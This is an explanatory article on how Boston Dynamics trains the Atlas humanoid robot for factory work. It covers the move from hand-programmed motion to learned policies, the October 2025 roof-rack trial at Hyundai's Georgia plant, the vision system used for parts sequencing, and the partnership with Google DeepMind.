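# How Boston Dynamics Trains Atlas for Factory Work, as Reported in January 2026

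## Atlas, Hyundai and the change from programmed to learned movement

Atlas is a humanoid robot, about as tall as an adult, that the American company Boston Dynamics is developing for factory work. In January 2026 the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* showed how the company teaches it new tasks. Staff steer the robot through a job in virtual reality or record their own movements for it to copy, and the robot does much of its practice in computer simulation. The programme also showed Atlas sorting roof racks in October 2025 at the Georgia car plant of Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker that controls Boston Dynamics.

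*60 Minutes* had also visited Boston Dynamics in 2021, when engineers still worked out Atlas's movements in advance. Between the two visits, the company replaced both the robot and its method of instructing it, two changes that are easy to confuse.

### The company and its owners

Marc Raibert, who built hopping robots as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. The company's early machines, including a four-legged military robot called BigDog, never got past the prototype stage, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics*, the report of the 2021 visit. The company now sells Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, and Stretch, which moves boxes in warehouses.

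Boston Dynamics has changed hands three times. Google bought it in 2013, Google's parent Alphabet announced a sale to the Japanese investment firm SoftBank in 2017, and Hyundai took 80 percent in 2021 at a valuation of about $1.1 billion, according to *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives the purchase price as $880 million, which matches 80 percent of that valuation.

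SoftBank kept a minority stake and the right to sell it to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics did not list its shares in the United States. Later investment rounds reduced the stake to 9.65 percent, and in July 2026 SoftBank used its right to sell, as Nam reported in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). The sale has since gone through. Hyundai affiliates and the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, now own the whole company, according to Byun in *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). Under the split Lee described in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* (2026), HMG Global, a joint investment firm of Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, gets 62.5 percent. Chung gets 25 percent and the logistics affiliate Hyundai Glovis gets 12.5 percent.

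Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and is also an early customer and a supplier. Atlas is due to start work in Hyundai's Georgia plant, and Hyundai Mobis is to supply the actuators, the motor units that drive the joints. Most published figures on Atlas come from Boston Dynamics, Hyundai or a research partner, all of which have a stake in the result.

Robert Playter, the Boston Dynamics chief executive who spoke to CBS on both visits, stepped down in February 2026. Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, took over on October 7, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026).

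### The hydraulic robot and its electric successors

The first Atlas dates from 2013. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked Boston Dynamics to develop a humanoid for search and rescue, according to Freethink's *Boston Dynamics retires dancing Atlas robot*. Several teams used Atlas at DARPA's robotics contest in 2015. A redesigned version could walk on snow and get up after a fall. IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* later described the robot bounding up steps.

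The Atlas that CBS filmed in 2021 stood nearly 5 feet tall and weighed 175 pounds (79 kg). Pressurized hydraulic fluid moved its limbs. A mechanic told CBS News that in the worst breakages, the bottom half of a robot came off the top, and only the hydraulic hoses held the halves together. A technician steered Atlas by remote control, setting its speed and direction, while the onboard computers kept it balanced and placed its feet. Raibert said the robot could manage its own body but could not act on a request to go and find a soda.

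In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and introduced a fully electric one, with Hyundai as the first customer to test it. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, a companion piece to the 2026 broadcast, describes the new hardware. No wires cross the rotating joints, so the head, torso and limbs can turn all the way round. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, said this also removes a common fault, because wires in moving joints eventually break. Each hand has three digits, one of which can swing round to act as a thumb, and the fingers have touch sensors.

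Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled the product version of Atlas on January 5, 2026 at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. The robot that picked itself up from the floor and walked around the stage was the earlier electric prototype, and an engineer was piloting it remotely, according to WBUR (2026). TechRadar reported that the product version stood still at the show.

Boston Dynamics also publishes results from a test stand made up of only the research robot's upper body. The table below lists the three electric machines separately. The research robot's height and weight come from The American Bazaar and eWeek's *Meet 'Atlas'* (2026). The joint counts come from Boston Dynamics, which counts degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, so an elbow that only bends counts as one.

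| Machine | Height and weight | Degrees of freedom | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Atlas, or "prototype" (filmed by CBS) | 5 ft 9 in (1.75 m), about 200 lb (91 kg) | 50 | Three digits with touch sensors; 7 degrees of freedom each |
| Atlas Manipulation Test Stand | Upper body only; no figures given | 29 | Same as the research Atlas |
| Product Atlas (January 2026) | Not in the launch announcement | 56 | Not in the launch announcement |

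A result on one of these machines does not necessarily apply to another. The test stand has tied rope, spread a tablecloth and handled a 22-pound (10 kg) car tire, but it has no legs and cannot fall over, so those tasks involved no balancing. The advertised reach of 2.3 meters and lifting strength of 50 kg are specifications of the product version and may not apply to the research robot shown in the footage.

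### How the older Atlas moved

The hydraulic robot's best-known performances were its parkour runs, in which it jumped between boxes, vaulted a barrier and did backflips. According to Boston Dynamics, engineers first designed each move on a computer using trajectory optimization, a calculation that searches for the best motion the robot's body and motors can manage. For a backflip, the calculation had to determine exactly how the limbs would launch the body and tuck in the air. The engineers then stored the finished motion in a library as a template.

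On the course, Atlas had a rough map of the obstacles and the moves to perform at each. A depth camera measured distances to the surroundings 15 times a second, software picked out the flat surfaces, and the robot selected the templates that best fitted them. If someone moved a box half a meter, Atlas would find it and jump there, but it stopped if the box was too far from its expected place.

A template never fits the real course exactly, and the job of closing the gap fell to model predictive control (MPC). The "model" is a formula for how the robot's body responds to its own actions. Let x stand for the robot's present state, such as its joint angles, speeds and lean, and u for the forces it applies. The model is then a function f that predicts the next state:

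x_next = f(x, u)

The controller measures x and uses f to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over a short period. It searches for the sequence that best follows the template while keeping the robot upright, begins to carry it out, then measures again and repeats the search. The engineers therefore did not need a template for every platform height. Jumping off a 52-centimeter platform differs little from jumping off a 40-centimeter one, and the controller could adjust for the difference. But it could not produce a new move, such as a switch from a fast forward jog straight into a backflip.

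The result was also unreliable. When one parkour video was filmed, Atlas performed its vault correctly only about half the time, according to The Robot Report. On the failed attempts, it cleared the barrier and then fell backwards.

Boston Dynamics later extended the method to handling objects. For parkour and dance, the model had covered little more than the robot's center of mass and its resistance to turning. Boston Dynamics says the newer model included every joint and the object in the robot's hands. When Atlas picked up a 7.5 kg wooden plank, the controller could predict how the plank's weight would pull on the body and adjust in advance. To make Atlas jump, turn and throw a tool bag onto a scaffold, the engineers supplied a jump from the library and a path for the bag, and the controller computed one motion that satisfied both.

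### Where a hand-built model runs short

A plank suits this method because it is rigid, so a position and an orientation describe it completely, and its weight stays the same. A tablecloth has no fixed shape, so x would have to include the position of every fold, and f would have to predict how all the folds move when a gripper pulls at one corner. Rope is difficult for the same reason, and tying it also takes a long series of grasps, each of which depends on how the last one turned out. Boston Dynamics lists rope, cloth and tires as extremely difficult for traditional robot programming for these reasons.

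A more detailed model only partly solves the problem. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that a simple model leaves out important details, but a complex one may take too long to compute while the robot is moving. When a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action, Atlas usually falls.

Loads that touch the body in several places make the problem harder. When a robot hugs a bulky object against its chest, any point of contact can slip or come loose, and each time one does, the forces the model must predict change abruptly.

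For a car factory, the variety of parts may matter more than any single awkward object. Engineers can measure and model one rigid part, but a plant handles a great many, in different positions and containers. Boston Dynamics called it impractical to prepare a reference motion for every combination of walking and handling. Layering motions, as with the tool bag, reduces the number of templates, but somebody still has to supply the path and a description of the object. The objection to the older approach is therefore mostly the labor it requires. Given enough time, a skilled team could program many of these tasks, but it would have to start again whenever the parts changed.

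### Policies and the two ways of training them

The newer approach replaces much of that design work with training. Engineers train a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next movements. If the camera image shows a cup to the left of the gripper, a policy for picking up cups should move the gripper left. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it behaves that way, without an engineer writing the rule.

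Besides camera images, the policy needs proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions, speeds and orientation. People have a similar sense, which lets them tell with their eyes shut whether an elbow is bent. Atlas gets this information from sensors in its body. Without it, the cameras could still show the cup, but the policy would have no reliable measure of where the arm was.

One way to train a policy is imitation learning. A person performs the task by controlling the robot, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network to produce the same actions from the same readings. During the CBS visit, a Boston Dynamics scientist in virtual reality gear used this method to teach Atlas to stack cups and tie a knot. The method is useful for tasks like knot-tying, which a person can demonstrate without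 being able to write down the physics of rope.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without needing recordings of the correct actions. The policy receives a numerical reward for how well each attempt went, and over many attempts it shifts toward actions that earn more. A designer teaching a robot to walk might give points for forward progress and deduct them for falls. According to Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot*, Boston Dynamics used this method to teach Atlas to lift a refrigerator, having it practice on what the company's engineers called an "absurdly large number of variations" of the appliance.

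That practice took place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings where falls cause no damage. Boston Dynamics was using simulation before it had learned policies. While developing the plank-carrying controller, engineers stood a simulated Atlas on one foot and hit it with a basketball at 20 meters per second. The robot kept its balance when it held a long pole but fell without one.

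Reinforcement learning still needs a model of physics, which the simulator provides, but it does most of the calculation during training. MPC has to finish its predictions while the robot is moving. A simulator can run for as long as the training takes, and engineers can vary the weight or friction between attempts so that the policy does not depend on a single exact value. Only tests on a real robot can show whether the skill works there.

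### Which method teaches what

Boston Dynamics mostly uses demonstrations to teach Atlas to handle objects and simulated practice to teach it to move its whole body. Demonstrations suit object handling because people can guide a gripper through a fiddly task, while cloth and small parts are hard to simulate faithfully. An operator in a headset cannot easily steer a robot through a cartwheel, but the robot's limbs are rigid and their weights are known, so they are far easier to simulate than cloth.

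The division is not strict. Atlas learned the refrigerator lift, a handling task, in simulation. Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute have also trained a single network, largely on demonstrations, that controls the feet as well as the hands. The two organizations announced their partnership in October 2024 in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their network can make Atlas step, squat and widen its stance to reach into a bin. Early versions of the virtual reality system could not record such tasks because the operator could not move the robot's feet.

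Kuindersma told CBS that instructing the robot is now "more about teaching, and demonstrations, and machine learning than manual programming", as quoted by The American Bazaar. The change is only partial, because the older software is still in use. The virtual reality system runs on model predictive control, which keeps Atlas balanced and its limbs from colliding while the operator moves. According to Boston Dynamics, the network trained on those demonstrations sends its commands through the same interface. The network sets where the hands and feet should go, and the controller must move them there without letting the robot fall.

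## Sorting roof racks at Hyundai's Georgia plant

CBS broadcast its *60 Minutes* report on Atlas learning factory work on January 4, 2026. Boston Dynamics had invited the programme to watch, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*. Correspondent Bill Whitaker visited the company's headquarters in Waltham, Massachusetts, where staff showed him how they teach the robot. He also went to Hyundai's new car plant near Savannah, Georgia, where Atlas was trying out a job.

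### The October trial

The Georgia plant employs nearly 1,500 people and already uses more than 1,000 industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026). Conventional factory robots are bolted in place, as eWeek notes, so they work best when every part arrives in the same spot. A robot that can walk might take over some of the fetching and sorting that people, rather than fixed machines, now do.

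In October 2025, Atlas tried sorting roof racks in the plant's parts warehouse for the assembly line. The task was close to parts sequencing, the first job Hyundai plans to give the robot. A line that builds several models needs the right part for each car as it arrives, so someone has to take parts out of their supply containers and put them in the order the line will need. Hyundai plans to start Atlas on this work in 2028 and to train the robots to assemble components by 2030, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026).

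Roof racks are also a sensible part to start with because they are rigid, whereas cloth and rope are difficult to handle because they change shape. Atlas still had to find each rack, grip it firmly and carry it without knocking it into anything.

Workers at the plant watched Atlas practice the sorting without human help, according to The Robot Report. Zack Jackowski, Boston Dynamics' general manager for Atlas, told Whitaker that this was the first time the robot had been out of the laboratory doing real work. The older hydraulic Atlas had left the laboratory in 2015, but that was to compete in the DARPA contest.

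It is less clear how "real" the work was in October. The American Bazaar also wrote that Atlas "practiced" the sorting, which suggests a rehearsal with real parts in a real warehouse. The published accounts do not establish whether the racks then went straight to the line, where a mistake could have put the wrong part beside a car, or whether workers checked or re-sorted them first, in which case a mistake would have had almost no effect.

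In the Waltham laboratory, engineers can arrange the lighting, floor and containers to suit the robot, but a working warehouse is laid out for people and has people moving around in it. Although the trial was a rehearsal, it showed that Atlas could do at least some of the job under those conditions.

### A single trial or continuous testing

The evidence supports a trial in October 2025 but does not show that Atlas kept working at the plant afterwards. The American Bazaar dates the roof-rack sorting to that month but does not say how long it lasted. eWeek wrote in January that Atlas "remains in testing", but did not say where. An Associated Press report from the same week described the Georgia plant as the place where Hyundai "plans to test out" the robot, which suggests that no test was running there at the time.

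Later reports do not establish whether any robots stayed in Georgia through the winter of 2025–26. In July 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) described the plant as preparing to bring in Atlas robots in 2028. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported that Atlas was training in Georgia by October 2026.

CBS showed the segment again on June 14, 2026, but the repeat is not evidence of a second visit or further testing. The episode description in CBS News' *Here Come the Humanoids, The Empty Rooms, Lamine Yamal* (2026) still presents the segment as showing the first time Atlas learned factory work in a real-world setting.

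### Autonomous and piloted performances

At CES, the day after the January broadcast, an engineer piloted Atlas from nearby as it walked around the stage. Jackowski said there that Atlas will move around on its own in real use, according to the Associated Press report *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (WBUR, 2026).

The two performances therefore tested different abilities. When a person pilots Atlas, the person looks and decides what to do, but the robot's software still has to keep it upright, which is difficult. The CES demonstration was good evidence that the software could do this, but it did not show whether Atlas could find an object in the room or choose what to do with it. In the warehouse, if the accounts are right, software had to locate each rack, choose how to hold it and put it in the correct place.

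Viewers cannot reliably tell by watching whether a robot is acting autonomously or being piloted. Atlas's piloted performance at CES in Las Vegas appeared flawless, and an operator can stand out of shot. For the October trial, the evidence of autonomy comes from what Boston Dynamics told CBS and what Whitaker could see on his visit. Jackowski said on the programme that Atlas was working autonomously, according to Weindl's *Atlas sorts car parts* on the German technology site Heise. This claim is easier to believe because the company was open about using a pilot in Las Vegas, but it is still the company's own claim.

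According to Boston Dynamics, the product version of Atlas can run autonomously, under teleoperation (direct control by a person) or through a steering interface on a tablet. A customer could have staff steer the robot through whatever it cannot manage alone. Future reports that Atlas is "working" in a factory will therefore need to specify how much of the time it works in each mode.

### What the coverage leaves out

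Aya Durbin, Boston Dynamics' director of product for Atlas, argued on a podcast in June that the real test of a humanoid is reliable performance in industry, not an impressive demo (Automated, 2026). Coverage of the October trial provides very little evidence of reliability. The CBS News companion article and the trade reports that quote the broadcast do not give a success rate, the number of attempts, the working speed or how often people had to step in. They also do not identify the method used to teach Atlas this skill.

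A success rate matters because a television segment has room for only a few placements, and a few correct ones are weak evidence that Atlas is nearly ready for the job. If Atlas placed 80% of racks correctly, it would still get five in a row right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but it would make about 20 mistakes over a hundred racks.

If Boston Dynamics published a success rate, how far anyone could trust it would depend on the number of attempts. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed on all ten attempts in about 6 percent of ten-attempt tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with similar confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. These figures generously assume that the attempts are independent. If one type of rack or one awkward position causes most of the failures, a test that happens to avoid it will greatly overstate how well the robot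 would do on the job.

Without a count of attempts, viewers also cannot know how typical the broadcast ones were. WBUR notes that robotics companies often prefer edited videos to live shows because they can cut the failures. The old parkour robot missed its vault in about half the takes for one video. CBS edited the Atlas footage itself and showed the robot falling over during the visit to Waltham, which counts against the idea that the programme hid its mistakes. But producers also cut for length, and they did not need to show a representative sample of the roof rack attempts.

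Speed affects whether the work is worth automating. If, hypothetically, a worker sorted a rack in 20 seconds and Atlas took a minute, Hyundai would need three robots to match that worker over a shift. A slow robot might still be useful if it could run through the night and build up a stock of sorted parts, but it cannot hold up the assembly line. Speed also changes what a success rate means, because a robot that pauses before every grasp has an easier task than one that must keep up with the line.

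"Without human help" may mean only that nobody was steering Atlas. Somebody could still have refilled the containers, straightened a badly placed rack or restarted the software after an error. Weindl was more cautious than The Robot Report, writing that Atlas did the task "largely without human assistance". This is weak evidence that people intervened, since he was describing the same broadcast and Heise published his article in translation. But it does show how loosely reporters describe autonomy. A better measure for a factory would be the average number of racks Atlas sorts before a person has to intervene.

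It is hard to estimate how much work a new part would take without knowing how Atlas was trained to sort roof racks. If Atlas learned from demonstrations, an operator could have to spend hours guiding it through new examples. If it learned in simulation, engineers would need a good digital model of the part and its container. Engineers may also have programmed some of the steps by hand, in which case a new part could require more manual programming.

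Atlas may well have learned to sort the roof racks through a large behavior model, a network trained largely on demonstrations. In August 2025, two months before the trial, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics announced that a model of this kind that they had trained was controlling Atlas through a long sequence of walking and handling. They said developers could add new abilities quickly and without new code. Weindl's description of the Georgia robot also starts with people demonstrating movements, followed by machine learning. But he was describing Atlas's training in general, and neither account connects the Toyota model to the roof racks. Until Boston Dynamics does so, the trial cannot be treated as evidence for that method over another.

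### How ready the companies think Atlas is

Heung-soo Kim, Hyundai's head of global strategy, gave the most favorable verdict. He told *60 Minutes* that Atlas's development was on track and "very successful" so far, and called it the start of a great journey. He did not say what Hyundai had measured. Hyundai had said in April 2025 that it planned to buy tens of thousands of robots from Boston Dynamics, so he was also defending a decision the company had already made.

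CBS News' *Could your future coworker be an AI-powered humanoid?* describes the Atlas robot CBS filmed as "not ready to join the workforce yet". The coverage agrees that full-time work is still years away but differs on who said so. The American Bazaar attributes the estimate to Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, while eWeek attributes it to Hyundai and Weindl to Boston Dynamics. The estimate fits Hyundai's plan to begin a gradual deployment in 2028, more than two years after the October trial.

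Tesla, BMW and Mercedes also wanted humanoids in their factories, but none had got past early pilots by January 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*.

"There are no humanoids that do that nearly as well as a person," Kuindersma told Whitaker, though he added that his team could now see a way to get there. The Robot Report's account suggests that he was talking about everyday activities such as putting on clothes, or pouring a cup of coffee and walking with it. The remark is a better guide to how far Atlas is from being a general worker whom a manager could move to any job in the plant. It does not mean that Atlas was bad at sorting roof racks, because those everyday activities are harder than moving a rigid bar.

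He told CBS News that one obstacle is controlling how hard Atlas's fingers squeeze, as well as where they go, when an operator teaches it by remote control. A part slips if the grip is too weak, and the gripper may damage it if the grip is too strong. A sturdy rack probably tolerates more error than a plastic clip or an electrical connector, which is another reason success with racks may not carry over to assembly.

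Playter agreed that there was "definitely a hype cycle" around humanoids. Investors had put as much as $4.6 billion into companies developing them in 2025, according to Forbes figures cited by The Robot Report, and Whitaker noted that financial institutions were predicting millions or even billions of robots. Playter explained the gap between expectations and progress by saying that software can advance very quickly, but reliable machines take time to build, and the robots also have to be affordable. The October footage offers no evidence on cost and very little on reliability.

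When Playter was asked about runaway robots, he said that anyone who saw how hard his staff had to work to get "some of the straightforward tasks" done would stop fearing them. He meant this as reassurance about safety, but it also implies that a job as simple to describe as sorting roof racks can take a great deal of preparation.

Playter predicted that robots would eventually do the most repetitive and backbreaking labor, but said people would still have to build, train, service and manage them. Jerald Roach, a senior assembly executive at the Georgia plant, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the technology was no threat to the human workforce. Both men had an interest in calming employees, and neither estimated how many jobs would be lost or created.

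Playter's point about supervision also matters for whether the robots will pay for themselves. If one technician can look after 20 of them, Hyundai could save a lot of labor. If each robot needs somebody close by to free a stuck part or restart it, Hyundai will save little, because the plant will need people to watch the robots instead of sorting roof racks.

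## Moving engine covers: how Atlas sees parts and plans a sequencing task

On October 30, 2024, a year before the roof-rack trial in Georgia, Boston Dynamics published a video of Atlas doing a similar job in a mock factory (Oitzman, 2024, *Atlas humanoid robot shows increasing competence in latest Boston Dynamics video*). The electric research robot moved engine covers from suppliers' containers to a sequencing dolly, a wheeled rack for the sorted parts. The company later explained how Atlas found and tracked parts like these, so the engine covers are a better guide to sequencing than the roof racks.

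### What Atlas did without a person

Boston Dynamics said in its notes to the video that there were "no prescribed or teleoperated movements" and that the software generated every motion as the robot worked. "Prescribed" movements would include stored templates like those behind the parkour runs. Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own* reported the robot's autonomy in the three-minute video as the company's claim.

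Atlas received a list of bin locations to move parts between, so it did not choose which cover went where. A car plant could reasonably supply such a list, because its production system already has the order in which cars will arrive. But with the list supplied, the video tested Atlas's ability to see and handle parts much more than its ability to plan. The robot also used what Boston Dynamics called a specialized grasping policy, so its skill with engine covers may not have carried over to parts of other shapes.

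By March 2025 the instructions had become a little more abstract. In another company video, Atlas filled a parts cart from a description of how the finished cart should look and where to find the parts (Oitzman, 2025, *Behind the scenes*). Software then had to plan the series of trips needed to put each part in its slot.

### The steps in moving one part

The table breaks the job into steps, based on the company's accounts of the engine covers and of Atlas's vision system.

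| Step | What the software has to work out | Main information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Find the container | Which shelving units are nearby and where each slot is | Camera images and a stored model of each unit |
| Identify the part | What the object is, and whether it lies in the open or inside a container | Camera images |
| Estimate its position | Where the part is and which way it is turned | Camera image compared with a digital model of the part |
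| Grasp it | Where to put the fingers | The estimated position and a grasping policy |
| Carry it | Whether the part has moved in the hand | Joint sensors, and cameras when the part is in view |
| Insert it | How the part lines up with the slot | The estimated positions of both |
| Check and retry | Whether the part went in | Vision, force sensing and proprioception |

A person does most of this without noticing. For a robot, an error at any step carries over into later steps. If Atlas picks up a cover slightly off-center and the software doesn't detect the error, the cover will also be off-center when it reaches the slot.

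### Finding the shelves and slots

*Making Atlas See the World*, a 2025 Boston Dynamics post by Czarnowski, Doherty and colleagues, described the robot's vision system. The accompanying video showed Atlas handling the engine covers again, according to Tomorrow's World Today.

Atlas first locates the shelving units, which the company calls fixtures. A neural network detects each fixture in the camera image, draws a box around it and marks its outer and inner points. The outer points are the four corners of the front face, and the inner points are the corners where the dividers between slots meet. The engineers chose a small network because a larger one might be more accurate but too slow for a moving robot.

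Those points are only positions in a flat picture. To find out how far away the unit is and at what angle it stands, the software uses a stored model of the unit with the true position of every corner. Let X_i be corner i in that model, p_i the pixel where the network found it, and T a guess at where the unit stands relative to the robot. In its simplest form, the software looks for the T that makes this sum as small as possible:

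E(T) = Σ |p_i − proj(T X_i)|²

Here proj calculates where a point in the room would appear in the camera image. If every corner appears left of its predicted position, the unit must be further left than guessed, and if the corners are more spread out than predicted, it must be closer.

The inner corners make the estimate more precise, but they look alike, and the software has to match each one to the right corner in the model. If it confused one divider with the next, its estimate would be off by one slot, and Atlas could put a cover in the wrong one. Boston Dynamics avoids this by making a rough estimate from the outer corners and using it to match the inner ones. When Atlas stands close to the unit and some outer corners drop out of view, the inner ones still provide plenty of points for the estimate.

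Whole units can also look identical, which is common in factories. The software tells them apart by tracking them over time and by using a rough layout supplied in advance, such as unit A standing half a meter to the right of unit B. The layout does not have to stay correct. In the 2025 video, an engineer moved a unit behind the robot, and Atlas corrected its estimate and replanned its movements.

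### Tracking a part in the hand

Many car parts are shiny, or dark with little contrast, so they are hard to see in a camera image. To locate one, Atlas's software uses a CAD model, a digital file of the part's shape, to draw the part as it would look from a guessed position. It compares the drawing with the camera image, adjusts the guess to reduce the difference and draws the part again. If it has no good first guess, it tries a batch of guesses, scores the results and refines the best one.

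Boston Dynamics trained this system on large amounts of computer-generated imagery. The company says the system works reliably on hundreds of factory items and can handle a new part without further training if it has the part's CAD model. Boston Dynamics' staff modeled those hundreds of items themselves, including their surface appearance, and Oitzman wrote in 2025 that a vehicle has "thousands and thousands" of parts. A carmaker should have design files for its own parts, but somebody would still have to prepare them.

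Once Atlas picks up a cover, its fingers may hide the part from the cameras. The tracking software, SuperTracker, then relies on the joint sensors. If the hand moves 30 centimeters to the left with a firm grip, the cover should have moved with it. Combining the joint readings with vision also helps the software detect when a part slips out of the hand.

The joint readings arrive faster than the visual estimates. By the time the vision system has located the cover in an image, the hand may have moved. SuperTracker therefore keeps a short history of both and finds which path for the part best fits all of it. The path has three numbers for position and three for orientation at each moment.

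The software also rejects visual estimates that look wrong. It starts the comparison from several slightly different guesses and checks that they lead to the same answer, and it discards any answer that puts the part too far from the fingers that should be holding it.

### How a small error spoils an insertion

Boston Dynamics says that if Atlas places a part "just a couple centimeters off in any direction", it might get stuck or fall. The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly small errors can use up that margin.

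Suppose a cover is 40 cm wide and the slot is 44 cm wide, which leaves 2 cm on each side. Suppose also that the camera in the robot's head points one degree away from where the software assumes. From one meter away, the slot then appears about 1.7 cm to one side of its true position (100 × tan 1° ≈ 1.7). If everything else is perfect, the cover still goes in, with 3 mm to spare.

Now suppose the cover has also slipped 5 mm in the hand and the software hasn't detected it. If it slipped in the same direction as the camera error, the total error is 2.2 cm and the edge of the cover hits the divider. If it slipped the other way, the total is 1.2 cm and the cover goes in. A robot with a constant camera fault could therefore succeed on most attempts and fail on a few, and engineers might blame the grip.

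Rotation also uses up the margin. A cover 50 cm long that enters the slot turned by 5 degrees needs a gap of about 44.2 cm (40 cos 5° + 50 sin 5°). It would jam before it was all the way in, even if Atlas had centered it perfectly.

This is why Boston Dynamics emphasizes calibration, which means measuring exactly how the camera images correspond to the position of the robot's body. Each robot comes out of assembly slightly different. Temperature changes and repeated knocks also change the alignment over time, so a robot that was accurate in the laboratory may not stay accurate on a factory floor. One test is to draw the software's model of Atlas's body over the live camera picture and see whether the arms and legs line up.

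Moving closer helps as well. From half a meter away, the same one-degree error shifts the slot by only 0.9 cm.

### Noticing a failure and trying again

Maginative's *Boston Dynamics Shows off Atlas Robot Doing Real-World Tasks Autonomously* describes a moment in the 2024 video when Atlas fails to insert a cover, repositions itself and tries again. Boston Dynamics said Atlas could also react to tripping, to bumping into its surroundings and to someone moving the shelving. In its 2025 post, the company said Atlas can also look for a dropped part on the floor and pick it up.

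A retry helps only if something changes between the attempts. If the cover hit the divider because of a wrong estimate and Atlas uses the same estimate again, the cover will hit it again. The robot needs to look at the slot again or use the force it sensed in its arm to work out which side was blocked.

### Physical intelligence and reasoning

Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behavior for Atlas, who co-wrote the vision post, divides the robot's software into two systems. In a 2026 interview with the technology writer John Koetsier, he used "physical intelligence" for the part that handles balance, agility and skills such as grabbing and moving things quickly. He used "reasoning intelligence" for the part that interprets the scene, works out the sequence of steps and judges whether an object looks heavy or needs a push.

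Physical intelligence keeps Atlas upright while it leans into a container and pulls out an engine cover. Oitzman noticed in the March 2025 video that Atlas was not always steady with heavy parts, and that its spine had to react to the forces through its arms as it placed them. The electric motors have to correct constantly, whereas hydraulic pressure helped hold the old robot's joints stiff.

The list of bin locations replaced much of the reasoning, because a robot can do the job by following the list as long as every container holds the right parts. Reasoning becomes important when a container is empty, a supplier has packed the wrong cover, or a part is damaged and should not go to the line, all of which workers handle routinely.

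Rodriguez gave the example of a job that changes after two weeks because the workflow changes or a new exception comes up. He wants the robot to adapt through experience or demonstration, without months of programming and checking. He said the company had invested heavily in reasoning over the past couple of years. AI and control software were still among the main bottlenecks, he said, because Atlas's body can do more than his team has yet got it to do. But he said walking and balance were "not that difficult anymore".

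The two systems overlap in practice. In Rodriguez's scheme, judging that a part looks heavy counts as reasoning, but the judgment is useful only if it changes how Atlas grips the part and braces its legs. The network that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute trained from demonstrations also spans both systems, since it takes a written instruction and sets where the hands and feet should go. In the vision post, Boston Dynamics said it was working toward a single model for Atlas in which perception and action are no longer separate processes.

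Some of the planning can also happen outside the robot. Boston Dynamics already has software that divides inspection points among a group of Spot robots, and it plans to connect Atlas to factory and warehouse systems through the same kind of software, sold as Orbit. Rodriguez said that connecting a new machine to a factory's management system is a large part of the cost of installing it.

### What Google DeepMind is meant to add

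On January 5, 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The companies aim to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into Atlas so that it can do a wide variety of industrial tasks, starting in car manufacturing. Rodriguez said Boston Dynamics needed a partner to develop new vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and output commands for the robot's motors.

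Boston Dynamics already had a network of roughly this kind from its work with Toyota. DeepMind's models are built on Gemini, its general AI model, which was trained on a far wider range of material than robot recordings. In principle, a robot with such a model could recognize a cracked cover without ever having been shown one. In *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, Crowe (2026) reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said real-world data is expensive to collect and that her team was looking for ways for Atlas to learn without seeing every object in advance. If that works, it would reduce the need to prepare a digital model of every part.

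Parada also said a robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation", except for tasks that need sensors it lacks. Consistency is hard to achieve, and if an operator in a headset gets a tight insertion right only some of the time, the recordings are a poor basis for learning it.

Boston Dynamics committed its entire 2026 supply of the product version of Atlas to DeepMind and Hyundai's training center. TechSpot reported in January that tests of Gemini-powered Atlas robots in Hyundai factories would begin soon.

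The results DeepMind published in July came from other robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's first model to control an entire humanoid. Told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in place. This is close to a sequencing task, except that the robot received an instruction in plain language instead of a list of bins. Parada thanked Boston Dynamics as a partner but did not show Atlas.

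She acknowledged that the robots still need to move faster. Constantin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that DeepMind's own figures showed they were slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Fitting a part into a tight slot could easily be one of those tasks.

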